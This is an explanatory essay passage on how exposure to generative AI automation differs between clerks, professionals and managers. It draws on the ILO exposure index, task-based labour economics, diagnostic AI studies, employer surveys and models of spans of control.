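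How much a promotion into management reduces exposure also depends on the management job, even within the same broad field. An accountant who became a finance manager would go down by 0.14 on the index, to 0.37, but one who became a manager of a bank or insurance branch would go down by only 0.04, to 0.47.

In law and general office work, most of the drop in score comes with the first step up from clerical work. Legal secretaries score 0.55, paralegals and similar staff 0.39, and lawyers 0.36, so lawyers score only 0.03 lower than paralegals despite their extra training. General office clerks score 0.60 and office supervisors 0.43. Becoming an office supervisor therefore makes a larger difference on this index than becoming a personnel specialist does, even though office supervisors rank below professionals in ISCO-08.

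The software scores have changed most. In the 2023 index, developers and ICT service managers had nearly equal scores, at 0.34 and about 0.31. By 2025 the developers' score had risen by 0.18 and the managers' by 0.13. Gmyrek and colleagues attribute the higher scores for digital occupations to models that could now handle images, audio and video and carry out multi-step tasks in software. The managers look safer than the developers today because their exposure grew more slowly.

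### Which tasks account for the fall in personnel work

ISCO-08 lists seven tasks for personnel clerks, five for personnel and careers professionals, and eleven for human resource managers. Singulariki's *Personnel Clerks* gives the clerks' highest exposure score as 0.68, for sending out job applications and announcements of openings and examinations. The professionals' highest score, in Singulariki's *Personnel and Careers Professionals*, is 0.53, for analysing the jobs in an organisation and writing job descriptions. Singulariki's *Human Resource Managers* gives the managers' highest score as 0.47, for overseeing the development of management information systems. That score is lower than the average for the clerks' tasks.

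The three tasks differ in how much of the result is a document. The clerk produces standard text and sends it. The specialist also produces a document, but first has to interview workers and supervisors to find out what they do. The manager oversees people who are building a system. Scores for the Polish tasks that the model used as comparisons follow the same pattern: 0.68 for issuing sales invoices, 0.48 for supervising the management of an IT department, and about 0.27 for cooperating with management.

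The model's written reasons explain the manager's low scores. For the information systems task, they list strategic alignment, decisions under uncertainty and dealings with stakeholders as work that needs human expertise. People who say managers are safe have more or less these qualities in mind. As with Frey and Osborne's scores, the fall in scores from specialist to manager therefore reflects the raters' beliefs about these qualities and isn't independent evidence that the qualities protect anyone from automation. The fall from clerk to specialist is better supported, since few people dispute that a language model can fill in and send a standard notice.

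The wording of the classification probably adds to the effect. World Of Taxonomy's *Human Resource Managers* reproduces the entry, in which these managers plan, direct and coordinate policies, and plan and organise procedures for recruitment, dismissal and wage negotiations. The opening of the entry does not mention the emails, slides and reports that managers write to do this work. A manager may spend a good part of her week writing these, and a model could draft most of them, but a rater who reads only about planning and organising negotiations will think of the negotiations rather than the documents.

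All tasks count equally, because neither ISCO-08 nor the Polish classification records how often people do each task or how important it is. Each of the specialist's five tasks therefore makes up 20 per cent of her score, and each of the manager's eleven about 9 per cent. Gmyrek and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest taking weights from O*NET or asking workers.

In personnel work, weighting the tasks differently could not make managers more exposed than clerks. However a human resource manager divides her time, her average can't exceed the 0.47 of her highest-scoring task, which is well below the clerks' 0.60. The order of specialists and managers is less certain. If the specialist's top task scores 0.53 and all five average 0.45, the other four average about 0.43. A specialist who mostly did those four would be less exposed than a manager who spent nearly all her time on information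 systems.

The gaps between the ranks also narrowed between the 2023 and 2025 editions of the index, with the gap between personnel clerks and managers shrinking from about 0.42 to 0.24. According to Singulariki's overview of the index, the score for clerks fell by 0.10, while the scores for specialists and managers rose by 0.02 and 0.08. Subtracting these changes from the 2025 scores gives 2023 scores of about 0.70 for clerks, 0.43 for specialists and 0.28 for managers.

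Some of that change comes from the method, since the 2023 scores came from GPT-4 without the survey or the expert review. Gmyrek and colleagues say that the earlier scores for tasks such as taking minutes and scheduling appointments, as high as 0.9, were too optimistic about full automation, and that two years of using the tools had shown how much human effort remained. The clerks' lower score is thus a correction and doesn't mean that AI became worse at their work. The rise in the managers' score may reflect better models, a different way of scoring, or both. The 2025 scores describe the technology at the start of that year.

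### Where exposure rises with rank

In health care, schools, restaurants and construction, the management job is the most exposed of the jobs the table lists for that field. A nurse scores 0.25 and a health service manager 0.36. The increase from primary teacher to education manager is almost the same size, and the increase from bricklayer to construction manager is more than twice as large.

The effect of promotion on exposure depends on which tasks a person gives up. A personnel clerk who moves up becomes less exposed because they give up forms and filing, which generative AI can largely do. A nurse who moves into management becomes more exposed because they give up dressing wounds and lifting patients, which AI cannot do, and take on budgets, rotas and reports, which it can at least help with.

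Two of these fields also have office jobs, which make the point more clearly than a comparison between fields. A medical secretary (0.53) who became a health service manager (0.36) would move down the index by 0.17, while a nurse who took the same job would move up by 0.11. In hotels, receptionists score 0.51, housekeeping supervisors 0.22 and managers 0.37. The hotel manager's job is therefore more exposed than the supervisor's but less exposed than the receptionist's, although the manager's authority and judgement are the same in both comparisons.

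Most management occupations have similar exposure scores, with 20 of the 30 in the index falling between 0.34 and 0.41. Professional occupations vary much more, from 0.13 for a residual group of creative and performing artists to 0.62 for financial analysts. Moving into management therefore usually lowers exposure for people whose current occupation scores well above 0.4 and raises it for those who start below 0.3. It makes practically no difference for a university teacher, at 0.37, who becomes an education manager.

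Retail is a mild exception. Shop assistants score 0.38 and shop supervisors 0.36, but managers in retail and wholesale trade score 0.44. The managers are the most exposed of the three, despite starting close to the management average.

Managers' scores may be alike because managing a clinic is similar to managing a building firm. But ISCO-08 also tends to describe managers in the same terms whatever they manage, and the prediction model scored each task by looking up others with similar wording. Two tasks that both begin with "planning, directing and coordinating" would tend to get similar scores even if the work differed. Some of the similarity is probably an artefact of the wording, and management jobs may differ more than their scores do.

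Weighting tasks equally also matters more in the hands-on fields, because tasks vary more within a job. The standard deviation of task scores, or how far they typically lie from the job's average, is 0.13 for nurses and 0.05 for health service managers. A nurse who spends much of her shift on records is more exposed than the job's average of 0.25, so a move into management would add less exposure for her than for a colleague who spends the day with patients.

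The comparison is evidence against the idea that moving up a hierarchy reduces exposure whatever job a person starts in. It does not show how exposed managers are in absolute terms, or that health service managers' work is easy to automate. Their score of 0.36 is the same as that of human resource managers.

### Why equal averages can fall into different classes

Gmyrek and colleagues sort occupations into six classes based on the average (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of each occupation's task scores. They call the four upper classes "gradients", a term unrelated to the exposure gradient across ranks. Reports about the index often quote the class instead of the score.

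| Class | Average | Condition on the spread | A management occupation in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | μ at least 0.6 | μ − σ at least 0.5 | None |
| Gradient 3 | μ from 0.5 to below 0.6 | μ + σ at least 0.5 | None |
| Gradient 2 | μ from 0.4 to below 0.5 | μ + σ at least 0.5 | ICT service managers |
| Gradient 1 | μ below 0.4 | μ + σ at least 0.5 | Hotel managers |
| Minimal exposure | μ below 0.5 | μ + σ above 0.4, but too low for the gradients | Finance managers |
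| Not exposed | All other occupations | | Policy and planning managers |

Hotel managers and finance managers both have an average exposure score of 0.37, but they fall into different classes because the classification also counts the standard deviation. Adding the hotel managers' standard deviation of 0.13 gives 0.50, just enough to class them as exposed (Gradient 1). Adding the finance managers' 0.04 gives 0.41, which puts them in the minimal exposure class. This distinction is reasonable. AI could largely take over a few of a hotel manager's tasks but do little of the others, while a finance manager's tasks are all moderately exposed, so AI may well change the two jobs in different ways.

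However, the classes are misleading as a ranking. Car, taxi and van drivers average only 0.28, but their tasks vary so much in exposure that they also fall in Gradient 1, above finance managers. Small differences can also change an occupation's class. Human resource managers and policy and planning managers both average 0.36, but a difference of 0.01 in the standard deviation puts the first group in the minimal class and the second in "not exposed".

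The classes also make exposure appear to fall more steadily up the occupational hierarchy than the average scores do. Of the 29 clerical occupations in the index, 28 fall into one of the four gradients, compared with 39 of the 92 professional occupations and only 6 of the 30 management occupations. The average scores, not weighted by employment, are 0.54 for clerical occupations, 0.38 for professional ones and 0.36 for management. Clerks score well above the other two groups, while professionals and managers are almost level, partly because the professional average combines nurses with programmers. Few management occupations fall into a gradient because their tasks cluster just below the thresholds.

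*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) treats jobs in Gradients 3 and 4 as at higher risk of automation, and jobs in Gradients 1 and 2 as more likely to be augmented by AI. On that reading, moving from personnel clerk (Gradient 4) to personnel specialist (Gradient 2) changes the kind of exposure as well as the amount. But the original raters were asked only how far AI could automate each task. A middling score might mean that AI would help a worker with the whole task, or that it would take over half the task and leave the employer needing fewer workers.

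They also compared skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in developing countries do much less non-routine analytical work than workers with the same occupational code in richer countries. A single worldwide score therefore overstates exposure in poorer countries. An accountant in a low-income country may do work closer to a bookkeeping clerk's than the ISCO-08 description implies. The gaps in exposure between ranks there could therefore differ from those in the table, which are based on Polish opinion and a standard list of tasks.

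## Non-routine judgement

Much professional and managerial work is non-routine, meaning that nobody can fully write down the rules for doing it. In the 2003 paper that popularised the task-based approach, the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that this protects workers from automation by computers. Employment and pay over the following years mostly supported their argument. But they assumed that a machine needs explicit rules, and current AI systems learn from examples.

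### What computers could and could not do

Autor, Levy and Murnane gave record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly as examples of routine tasks, which a conventional program can carry out step by step. Their non-routine examples included medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing others, but also truck driving and cleaning. Non-routine work therefore exists at both ends of the pay scale.

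They predicted that as computers became cheaper, firms would use them instead of people for routine tasks. Firms would also want more people for non-routine analysis and problem-solving, because computers give those people faster calculations and more information. For example, a database can do a personnel clerk's filing and help a personnel manager decide where to cut costs. Clerks spent more of their time on routine tasks than professionals and managers did, so both effects favoured the higher ranks.

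Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* compares official American job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using a language model to classify the tasks. Routine tasks fell from 50 to 32 per cent of the total, while abstract tasks, such as analysis and planning, rose from 33 to 54 per cent. Two thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine. The pattern is much weaker when tasks are weighted by employment. By that measure, 46 per cent of the removed tasks were routine and 44 per cent were abstract, so jobs were losing a substantial amount of abstract work even before AI.

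Employment shares and pay grew more for managers and professionals than for clerical workers, as the claim about ranks predicts. In 1980, clerical and administrative workers accounted for about 16 per cent of hours worked in the United States. Their share then fell by about one percentage point per decade until 2018, while the professionals' share rose by 1.7 points per decade and the managers' by 1.1. Over the same period, real hourly pay grew by about 4 per cent per decade for clerical workers, 7 per cent for professionals and 9 per cent for managers. These figures don't isolate the effect of computers, because education and foreign trade also changed a great deal.

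### Learning without written rules

An experienced recruiter may be good at shortlisting applicants without being able to explain how she does it, so a programmer could not turn her skill into instructions. But a developer can give a machine-learning system thousands of past applications along with her decisions. Training adjusts the numbers inside the system until its answers are close to hers. This doesn't require anyone to write down the rule, and people may still be unable to state it after training.

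The boundary between routine and non-routine work has moved as machines have taken on tasks once thought to need human judgement. Autor, Levy and Murnane classed reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque and driving through city traffic as non-routine because programmers could not reduce them to rules. Machines now read cheques, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. Frey and Osborne made a similar assumption about what machines could not learn when they treated creative and social intelligence as bottlenecks to automation.

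To learn from examples, a system needs enough cases that resemble the task, and its developers need some way to tell good answers from bad ones. A system trained only to copy recruiters' decisions will also copy their mistakes. To do better than the recruiters, it needs to learn from results, such as how well the people they hired performed, but the firm has no such results for the people it rejected.

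These requirements divide professional work differently from the old distinction. Diagnosing a rare disease should be easier for a system that learns from examples than deciding whether a firm should open a second office. Diagnosis takes years of training, but a laboratory can often confirm the answer, and medical journals have published many worked cases. The decision about the office may need no formal qualification, but the firm makes it once, waits years for the result and never learns what would have happened otherwise.

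### Tests of professional judgement

Diagnosis is now among the best-tested kinds of professional judgement. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied an October 2026 study in *Science*. In the study, generalist physicians and an AI system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases. The AI correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases, against 36 per cent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent.

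In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, 2025), the doctor or AI starts with a short summary of the case. They then ask questions and order tests, and a separate program reveals each finding only on request, so the task requires more than answering an exam question. MAI-DxO makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and weigh the cost of further tests. The method improved the results of models from six families, so the gain doesn't depend on one company's model.

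The hard set consisted of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Physicians without reference materials got 22 per cent right. Textbooks and internet searches therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap between physicians and the AI.

The report also cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would handle cases this hard in a real hospital. The study therefore doesn't show that AI is better than the doctors who would normally make these diagnoses. It is still strong evidence about generalists, who are professionals by any classification. The emergency cases are also closer to generalists' usual work.

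The simulation also leaves out other parts of the job. Someone had already examined each patient and recorded the findings, whereas a practising doctor has to notice what is worth recording. Every journal case also had an accepted diagnosis for scoring the answers. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish whether patients would be better off. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

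An earlier study in *Science* partly fills the gap left by simulated cases. The epocrates synopsis of it, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), reports that OpenAI's o1, now an old model, outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases. The synopsis suggests using such models for second opinions, especially early in a patient's care, when doctors have little information. This casts doubt on the view that incomplete information is enough to protect professional judgement from automation. However, the synopsis recommends the models only as an aid to doctors until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive.

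AI does less well when it has to produce a whole piece of professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. These tasks are more realistic than simulated cases, but they all come from one organisation, which also set the standard. A model that falls short of that standard could still be useful, since an employee might correct a flawed draft faster than she could write one.

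An AI agent can answer a question correctly and still leave out something the client should know. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Sellers can exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they have lived in the property for at least two of the previous five years. The agent correctly concluded that she would qualify on either date, but did not warn her that she would no longer qualify if the sale was delayed beyond about the end of August 2027.

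A good adviser would have mentioned the deadline without being asked. The benchmark uses incomplete instructions and conflicting records to test for this kind of initiative, across 50 cases and 1,789 files. But one omission is not enough to estimate how often AI agents or human advisers make such mistakes. Surge AI also sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing what models still need to learn.

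*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on difficult work in 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. In early November the best model scored 12 per cent. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month. The benchmark's developers left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect AI to have less effect, so scores on its 206 tasks do not describe professional work as a whole.

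A low score is also hard to interpret without a human score on the same tasks. The physicians in Microsoft's study scored only 36 per cent on a set of hard cases. The work-product tests therefore give stronger evidence that AI is unreliable at whole assignments than that professionals are better at them. The medical studies compare AI with physicians directly, but on a narrower task with a known answer.

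These results suggest that AI can match or exceed professionals at reaching a conclusion but is still weak at turning it into finished work. In the personnel specialist's job, an AI might pick the best applicant from a file but fail to detect that the job description is out of date. Her employer would still need someone to catch the error, but perhaps fewer people to read applications.

### What happens to the rest of the job

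Automation can raise or lower pay, depending on which tasks it takes over. Autor and Thompson explain why with a model based on expertise, meaning the ability to do particular tasks. In the model, a worker can do any task that requires her level of expertise or less. To enter an occupation, she must be able to do every task in it that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter.

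This example applies the model to a personnel specialist with four tasks. The levels of expertise are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Expertise needed | If AI takes the easier tasks | If AI takes the harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping employment records | 0.2 | AI | Specialist |
| Matching applications to vacancies | 0.3 | AI | Specialist |
| Analysing jobs and writing descriptions | 0.7 | Specialist | AI |
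| Advising managers on recruitment | 0.8 | Specialist | AI |
| Average of the specialist's tasks | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

AI automates half of the tasks in both cases, so an exposure score that only counts tasks would be the same. If AI takes the easier half, the specialist spends all her time on work that few people can do. The model then predicts higher pay but fewer jobs relative to other occupations. If AI takes the harder half, anyone with a level of 0.3 can do the job, possibly including the clerk. Pay therefore falls and employment rises, at least at first.

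Between 1980 and 2018, computers changed two clerical occupations in opposite ways. They took over much of accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping, leaving them with more problem-solving. These clerks' average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For stock and inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert tasks, such as computing prices, leaving them to count stock and fill shelves. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

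Both occupations were clerical and highly exposed to computers, so neither rank nor exposure would have predicted which clerks would gain. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in accounting jobs, which is that firms had all the bookkeeping they needed once computers made clerks more productive.

Employment and pay both grew for professionals as a group, as the figures above show, even though the expertise their work required also rose slightly. The model allows for this because gaining tasks and gaining expertise have separate effects. Across 303 occupations, a 10 per cent increase in the number of tasks went with about 14 per cent more employment over a decade, while a rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 per cent less. Professionals probably gained enough new work to outweigh the higher barrier to entry.

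Required expertise rose almost four times as fast in clerical work as in professional or managerial work. Computers thus made the average remaining clerical job more demanding, even as clerical work shrank as a share of employment.

The evidence for the model is stronger on pay than on employment. When Autor and Thompson looked specifically at the removal of routine tasks, the predicted effect on employment was statistically significant only after they left out four occupations in which employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. Leaving them out makes sense when testing a model in which every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do, but it excludes the cases people worry about most, in which a worker's whole job disappears.

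The measure of expertise also works badly for managers. Autor and Thompson count a task as more expert if its description uses rare words from a specialised field, so "elasticity" counts for more than "inflation". Descriptions of executive work are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency", which score low. Among managers, unlike in most other groups, occupations with higher measured expertise tend to pay less. The history is therefore weak evidence on whether automation makes a particular manager's job more or less expert.

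Computers mostly automated professionals' easier tasks, but AI will not necessarily do the same. The basic model assumes that automation starts with the least expert tasks and works upwards, although Autor and Thompson note that tasks could be automated in any order. Diagnosing the hardest cases is among the most expert tasks a generalist physician does. If AI could do it reliably and a nurse could do the rest of the job, the model would predict more competition for the physician's job and lower pay.

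In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson explains that satellite navigation made taxi drivers' knowledge of local streets much less valuable, so wages fell and many more people became drivers. Physicians have more protection than taxi drivers did, because the law limits who can prescribe and operate. Their licence would still protect them even if their judgement no longer set them apart.

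### Managers choosing between AI and a new employee

Employers can act on their beliefs about AI before its capabilities are established. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, tested those beliefs in a survey experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. The survey was addressed to chief executives, and in an earlier round about 73 per cent of respondents were chief executives or board members. The managers responded between June and August 2026.

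Each manager imagined that the firm needed more long-term capacity for work that entry-level employees typically do. For 730 firms, chosen at random, the work was standardised and clearly structured, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer enquiries. For the other 705, it required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring someone, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

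Managers' willingness to use AI in place of a hire averaged 3.2 for the simple tasks and about 2.7 for the complex ones. With controls for the type of firm, the respondent and their experience with AI, the difference was 0.54 points. Managers therefore see judgement as a reason to hire a person, even for a junior job. But complexity on its own explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in their answers. Firms that used more kinds of AI were also more willing to use it in place of a hire, and using two more kinds was associated with an increase about as large as the drop for complex tasks. This is only a correlation, but managers may come to trust AI with complex work as they get used to it.

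Managers also rated how important it was for a person to review the AI's work. The average rating was 4.3 out of 5 for simple tasks, and complexity raised it by only 0.15. Few managers seem to want AI to work unsupervised on any task, so the need for review does little to distinguish judgement from routine work.

Before reading the scenario, managers also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. Most expected no effect. For entry-level employees, 31 per cent expected to hire fewer and 5.5 per cent expected to hire more. For experienced employees, the figures were 25 and 10 per cent. Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would increase the hiring of experienced people, because someone has to supervise it, but managers on average expected a decrease for this group too, though a smaller one.

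All of these answers are stated intentions. Rost and Stephany point out that a real decision would depend on wages, the cost of the software and the quality of the applicants, none of which the scenario specified. Some firms ticked only a box saying they already used AI for such tasks. These firms have no score on the five-point scale, so the averages probably understate how willing firms are to replace a hire. The complex version also changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell whether judgement, context or independence mattered most.

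Both versions in the experiment described junior work and differed only in the tasks, so it did not compare ranks. Managers' answers changed with the tasks. If managers act as they say they would, a junior employee who handles unusual enquiries has some protection that a colleague doing standard analyses lacks.

### Which kinds of judgement are hard to replace

Judgement offers little protection from automation when the facts are on record and someone can check the answer, however much training the work requires. Difficult diagnoses are the clearest example. AI is likely to have more trouble when results take years to appear, important facts are missing, or competent people disagree about what a good answer would be. Each of these conditions makes it harder to train a system and to know when to trust it.

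Missing information matters less than it used to, because AI can now ask for what it needs. In the medical studies, it chose which questions to ask and reasoned well from limited facts. It is still at a disadvantage when nobody has recorded the facts, for instance when a personnel manager knows from experience that two team leaders can't work together. This may change as firms record more of their meetings and messages.

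Long delays between decisions and their results are probably a more durable obstacle to automation. A personnel manager who redesigns a firm's career paths may wait five years to see whether people stay, and by then the labour market will have changed too. Neither she nor an AI system gets many chances to learn from such decisions. None of the tests above measured judgement over such a long period, so they can't show whether AI would do worse than she would.

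When a decision has no checkable answer, it is difficult to show that AI is good enough and equally difficult for a manager to show that she is better. A firm that cannot tell whether she is better might choose the cheaper option, unless it wants a particular person to be responsible for the decision.

Managers probably make more of these slow and uncheckable decisions than clerks or professionals do, which gives some support to the claim that moving up the hierarchy reduces exposure to automation. But people outside management make them too. A specialist who investigates harassment complaints has to decide whom to believe when there are no witnesses, and may never find out whether she was right. If we consider only the judgement each job requires, hers is safer than that of a personnel manager who spends most of her week approving leave and checking salaries against a pay scale, because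 AI could learn the manager's judgements and her firm could verify them.

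## Leadership, authority and accountability

People often argue that managers are safe from automation because a machine cannot lead. "Leadership" covers at least three parts of a manager's job, and AI faces different limits in each. A personnel manager coordinates work when she assigns cases to her specialists and answers the questions they can't. She exercises authority when she refuses leave or dismisses someone. She also answers for results, so if the office turns down applicants unlawfully, her employer will expect her to explain why.

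Coordination mostly involves collecting information and passing it on, so AI's limits there are technical and shrink as it improves. Software can also exercise some authority already. A ride-hailing app, for example, can assign trips to a driver and lock him out of his account. This kind of authority is limited mainly by what the law allows and what people will accept. Accountability for results is inherently a legal and social arrangement. An employer can stop using a program, but nobody can fine it or take away its licence.

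### How many managers a firm needs

Exposure scores estimate how much of a manager's own work AI could do. But the number of managers a firm needs also depends on how often the people below them need help. Economists study this with models of knowledge hierarchies, the first of which Luis Garicano published in 2000. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys the models that followed.

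In the basic model, work is a stream of problems, some common and some rare. Teaching everyone to solve all of them would cost too much, so workers learn the common ones and pass the rest up to a manager who has learned the rare ones. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this management by exception. Every question takes some of the manager's time, even if she turns out not to know the answer, and this limits her span of control, the number of people who report to her:

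span of control = 1 / (time per question × share of problems passed up)

The unit of time is the time a worker spends on one problem, which is an hour in this example. Suppose each personnel specialist handles one case an hour and passes 20 per cent of cases to a manager, who spends half an hour on each. Ten specialists then send her two cases an hour, which fills her time, so her span is 1 / (0.5 × 0.2), or 10. If an AI tool lets the specialists solve more cases themselves, so that they pass up only 10 per cent, the span rises to 20. An office with 200 specialists then needs 10 managers instead of 20, even though AI has not taken over any managerial tasks.

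The table compares this with other ways in which AI could change the same office. All the figures are invented.

| Change | Specialists | Questions per hour | Hours per question | Managers | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| AI helps specialists solve more cases | 200 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| AI halves the manager's time per question | 200 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 | 20 |
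| AI takes over half of all cases, easy and hard alike | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| AI takes over 100 easy cases | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 |

Managers can also lose their jobs because they have fewer people to manage. If AI takes over half of all cases, the office needs half as many specialists and therefore half as many managers, even though each remaining manager's job is unchanged. But if AI takes only easy cases, which the specialists never passed up, all the hard cases still reach the managers, and the office needs as many managers as before. An exposure score built from managers' tasks would miss nearly all of these differences, because it could measure only the time AI saves on each question.

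Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, using a fuller model in which AI makes confident mistakes that only someone with the relevant knowledge can catch. As AI improves, the span of control first narrows and then widens. When firms use AI to automate front-line work, they initially need fewer workers but about as many experts. Later they hire more knowledgeable workers, who check the AI's output and refer fewer problems to experts, so each expert can support more workers.

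There is some evidence for the first stage. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 to 10 per cent within six quarters, mainly by hiring less, while senior employment hardly changed. Senior employees are not necessarily managers, so this is only indirect evidence about spans.

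In a large firm, a wider span of control can also remove a whole layer of management. With a span of 10, a firm with 8,000 front-line workers needs 800 managers directly above them, then 80, 8 and 1, or 889 managers in four layers. With a span of 20, it needs 400, 20 and 1, or 421 managers in three layers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves a general version of this. It also shows that the pressure to replace people with AI can peak at the middle levels of a hierarchy, contrary to the usual claim that exposure falls at every step up. This peak is a theoretical possibility, and data are needed to show how often it occurs.

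Most managers also have work of their own, which the formula ignores. Harter's *Span of Control* reports Gallup surveys in which 97 per cent of American managers did some work besides leading others, and this took up a median of 40 per cent of their time. In the first row of the table, a manager with only 60 per cent of her time free for questions could support six specialists instead of ten. If AI then took over her non-management work, in this case written reports and case files, she could support four more people, and the office would need fewer managers.

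### AI as a worker and AI as an adviser

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents to the same kind of hierarchy. People with less knowledge become workers, and those with more become "solvers", who answer the workers' questions. The AI agents all have the same level of knowledge, and in the main version of the model they can do either job.

A higher rank protects people from AI only while AI can solve fewer problems than people at that rank. If AI can solve about as many problems as a routine worker, it lowers the price of routine work and raises demand for people who can solve the rest, so some workers move up to become solvers. If it can solve about as many as a solver, the least knowledgeable solvers move down into routine work.

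AI also changes spans of control, the number of workers each solver supports. In one of Ide and Talamàs's illustrations, AI can solve 42.5 per cent of problems alone and each question takes half a unit of time, so by the formula a person can support about 3.5 AI workers. If AI can solve 85 per cent, the person can support about 13. When AI can solve as many problems as a solver, everyone who remains a solver has a wider span. When it can solve only as many as a worker, the best solvers' spans shrink because they switch from supporting the most capable human workers to AI agents that need more help.

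Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only advise. A personnel office might let a chatbot answer specialists' questions about employment law but not handle a case. Such a tool benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because it helps them without competing for their work, but it competes with the most knowledgeable people, whose role is to give advice. An employer that limits AI to advising in order to protect its staff may therefore put more pressure on the manager than on the specialists.

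Nobody becomes unemployed in the main model, because Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work than people and machines can do. In an extension without that assumption, everyone who knows less than AI loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people handle the problems AI can't solve. The model does not include authority, so a senior specialist who answers colleagues' questions would count as a solver even if she has no say over anyone's pay or leave.

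### Whether spans can widen without limit

If AI could drive the time a manager needs for each team member to zero, one manager could run a firm of any size. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models what happens if some decisions always need a person. Each team member takes a share of the manager's time, and AI can shrink only part of that share:

time per team member = *f* + (*c* − *f*) / (1 + *k*)

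Here *c* is the share of time before AI, *f* is the part that AI cannot remove, and *k* rises with the AI available to the firm. Suppose *c* is 0.10 and *f* is 0.02. The span is 10 without AI, about 17 when *k* is 1 and 33 when *k* is 7. As *k* rises further, the span approaches 50 but never exceeds it.

In this example, AI could still eliminate up to four fifths of the managers, so the limit protects management as an occupation far better than it protects individual managers. Farach assumes the limit exists and does not measure it. It could reflect accountability or decisions that AI makes badly. As evidence on such decisions, Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues in which AI models had to choose between ways of continuing a piece of work. The models averaged 62 per cent accuracy when the deciding evidence was already available and 21 per cent when it would emerge only after much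 more work. Improvements in AI models will lower the limit if it is technical, but not if it comes from the law.

### Software that assigns and monitors work

Software could take over part of a manager's coordination work long before chatbots. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* studied programs that let colleagues share tasks and follow each other's progress. Using data on 3,017 listed American firms from 2010 to 2019, it compared changes at firms that adopted the software with changes at those that did not. Adopters' managerial intensity, roughly the weight of managers in the workforce, fell by 3 per cent. In job advertisements for non-managers, adopters also sought 5 to 7 per cent more of the skills associated with making decisions at lower levels of the firm.

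The effect is small, but this software only displays who is doing what, and someone still has to notice that a task is late and act on it. AI agents can do more of this work. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) describes companies that use them to schedule meetings, track progress and report on it. Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, told Goldman that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to coordinate people's work. If this one executive's estimate is roughly right, coordination is a large part of middle management, and AI does it fairly well.

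Introducing AI also creates work for managers. Research from the business school IESE, reported in Startups Magazine, concluded that integrating AI might increase managerial intensity because the systems need constant tuning, monitoring and ethical oversight. The researchers studied job vacancies up to 2022, so they measured whom firms wanted to hire. A firm could well advertise for managers to run its AI projects while cutting the jobs of managers who passed on information.

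### Whether firms have removed managers

The best evidence on different levels of the hierarchy comes from comparing firms, and most of it predates generative AI. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, used résumés to follow listed American firms outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. Van Reenen (2022), who discussed the paper at a conference, put the sample at 1,218 firms. Babina and colleagues measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its staff with AI skills. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a 1.6 per cent rise in the share of junior employees and falls of 0.8 per cent in the share of middle managers and 0.7 per cent in the share of senior managers. These figures are presumably percentage points, since the three changes nearly cancel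 out.

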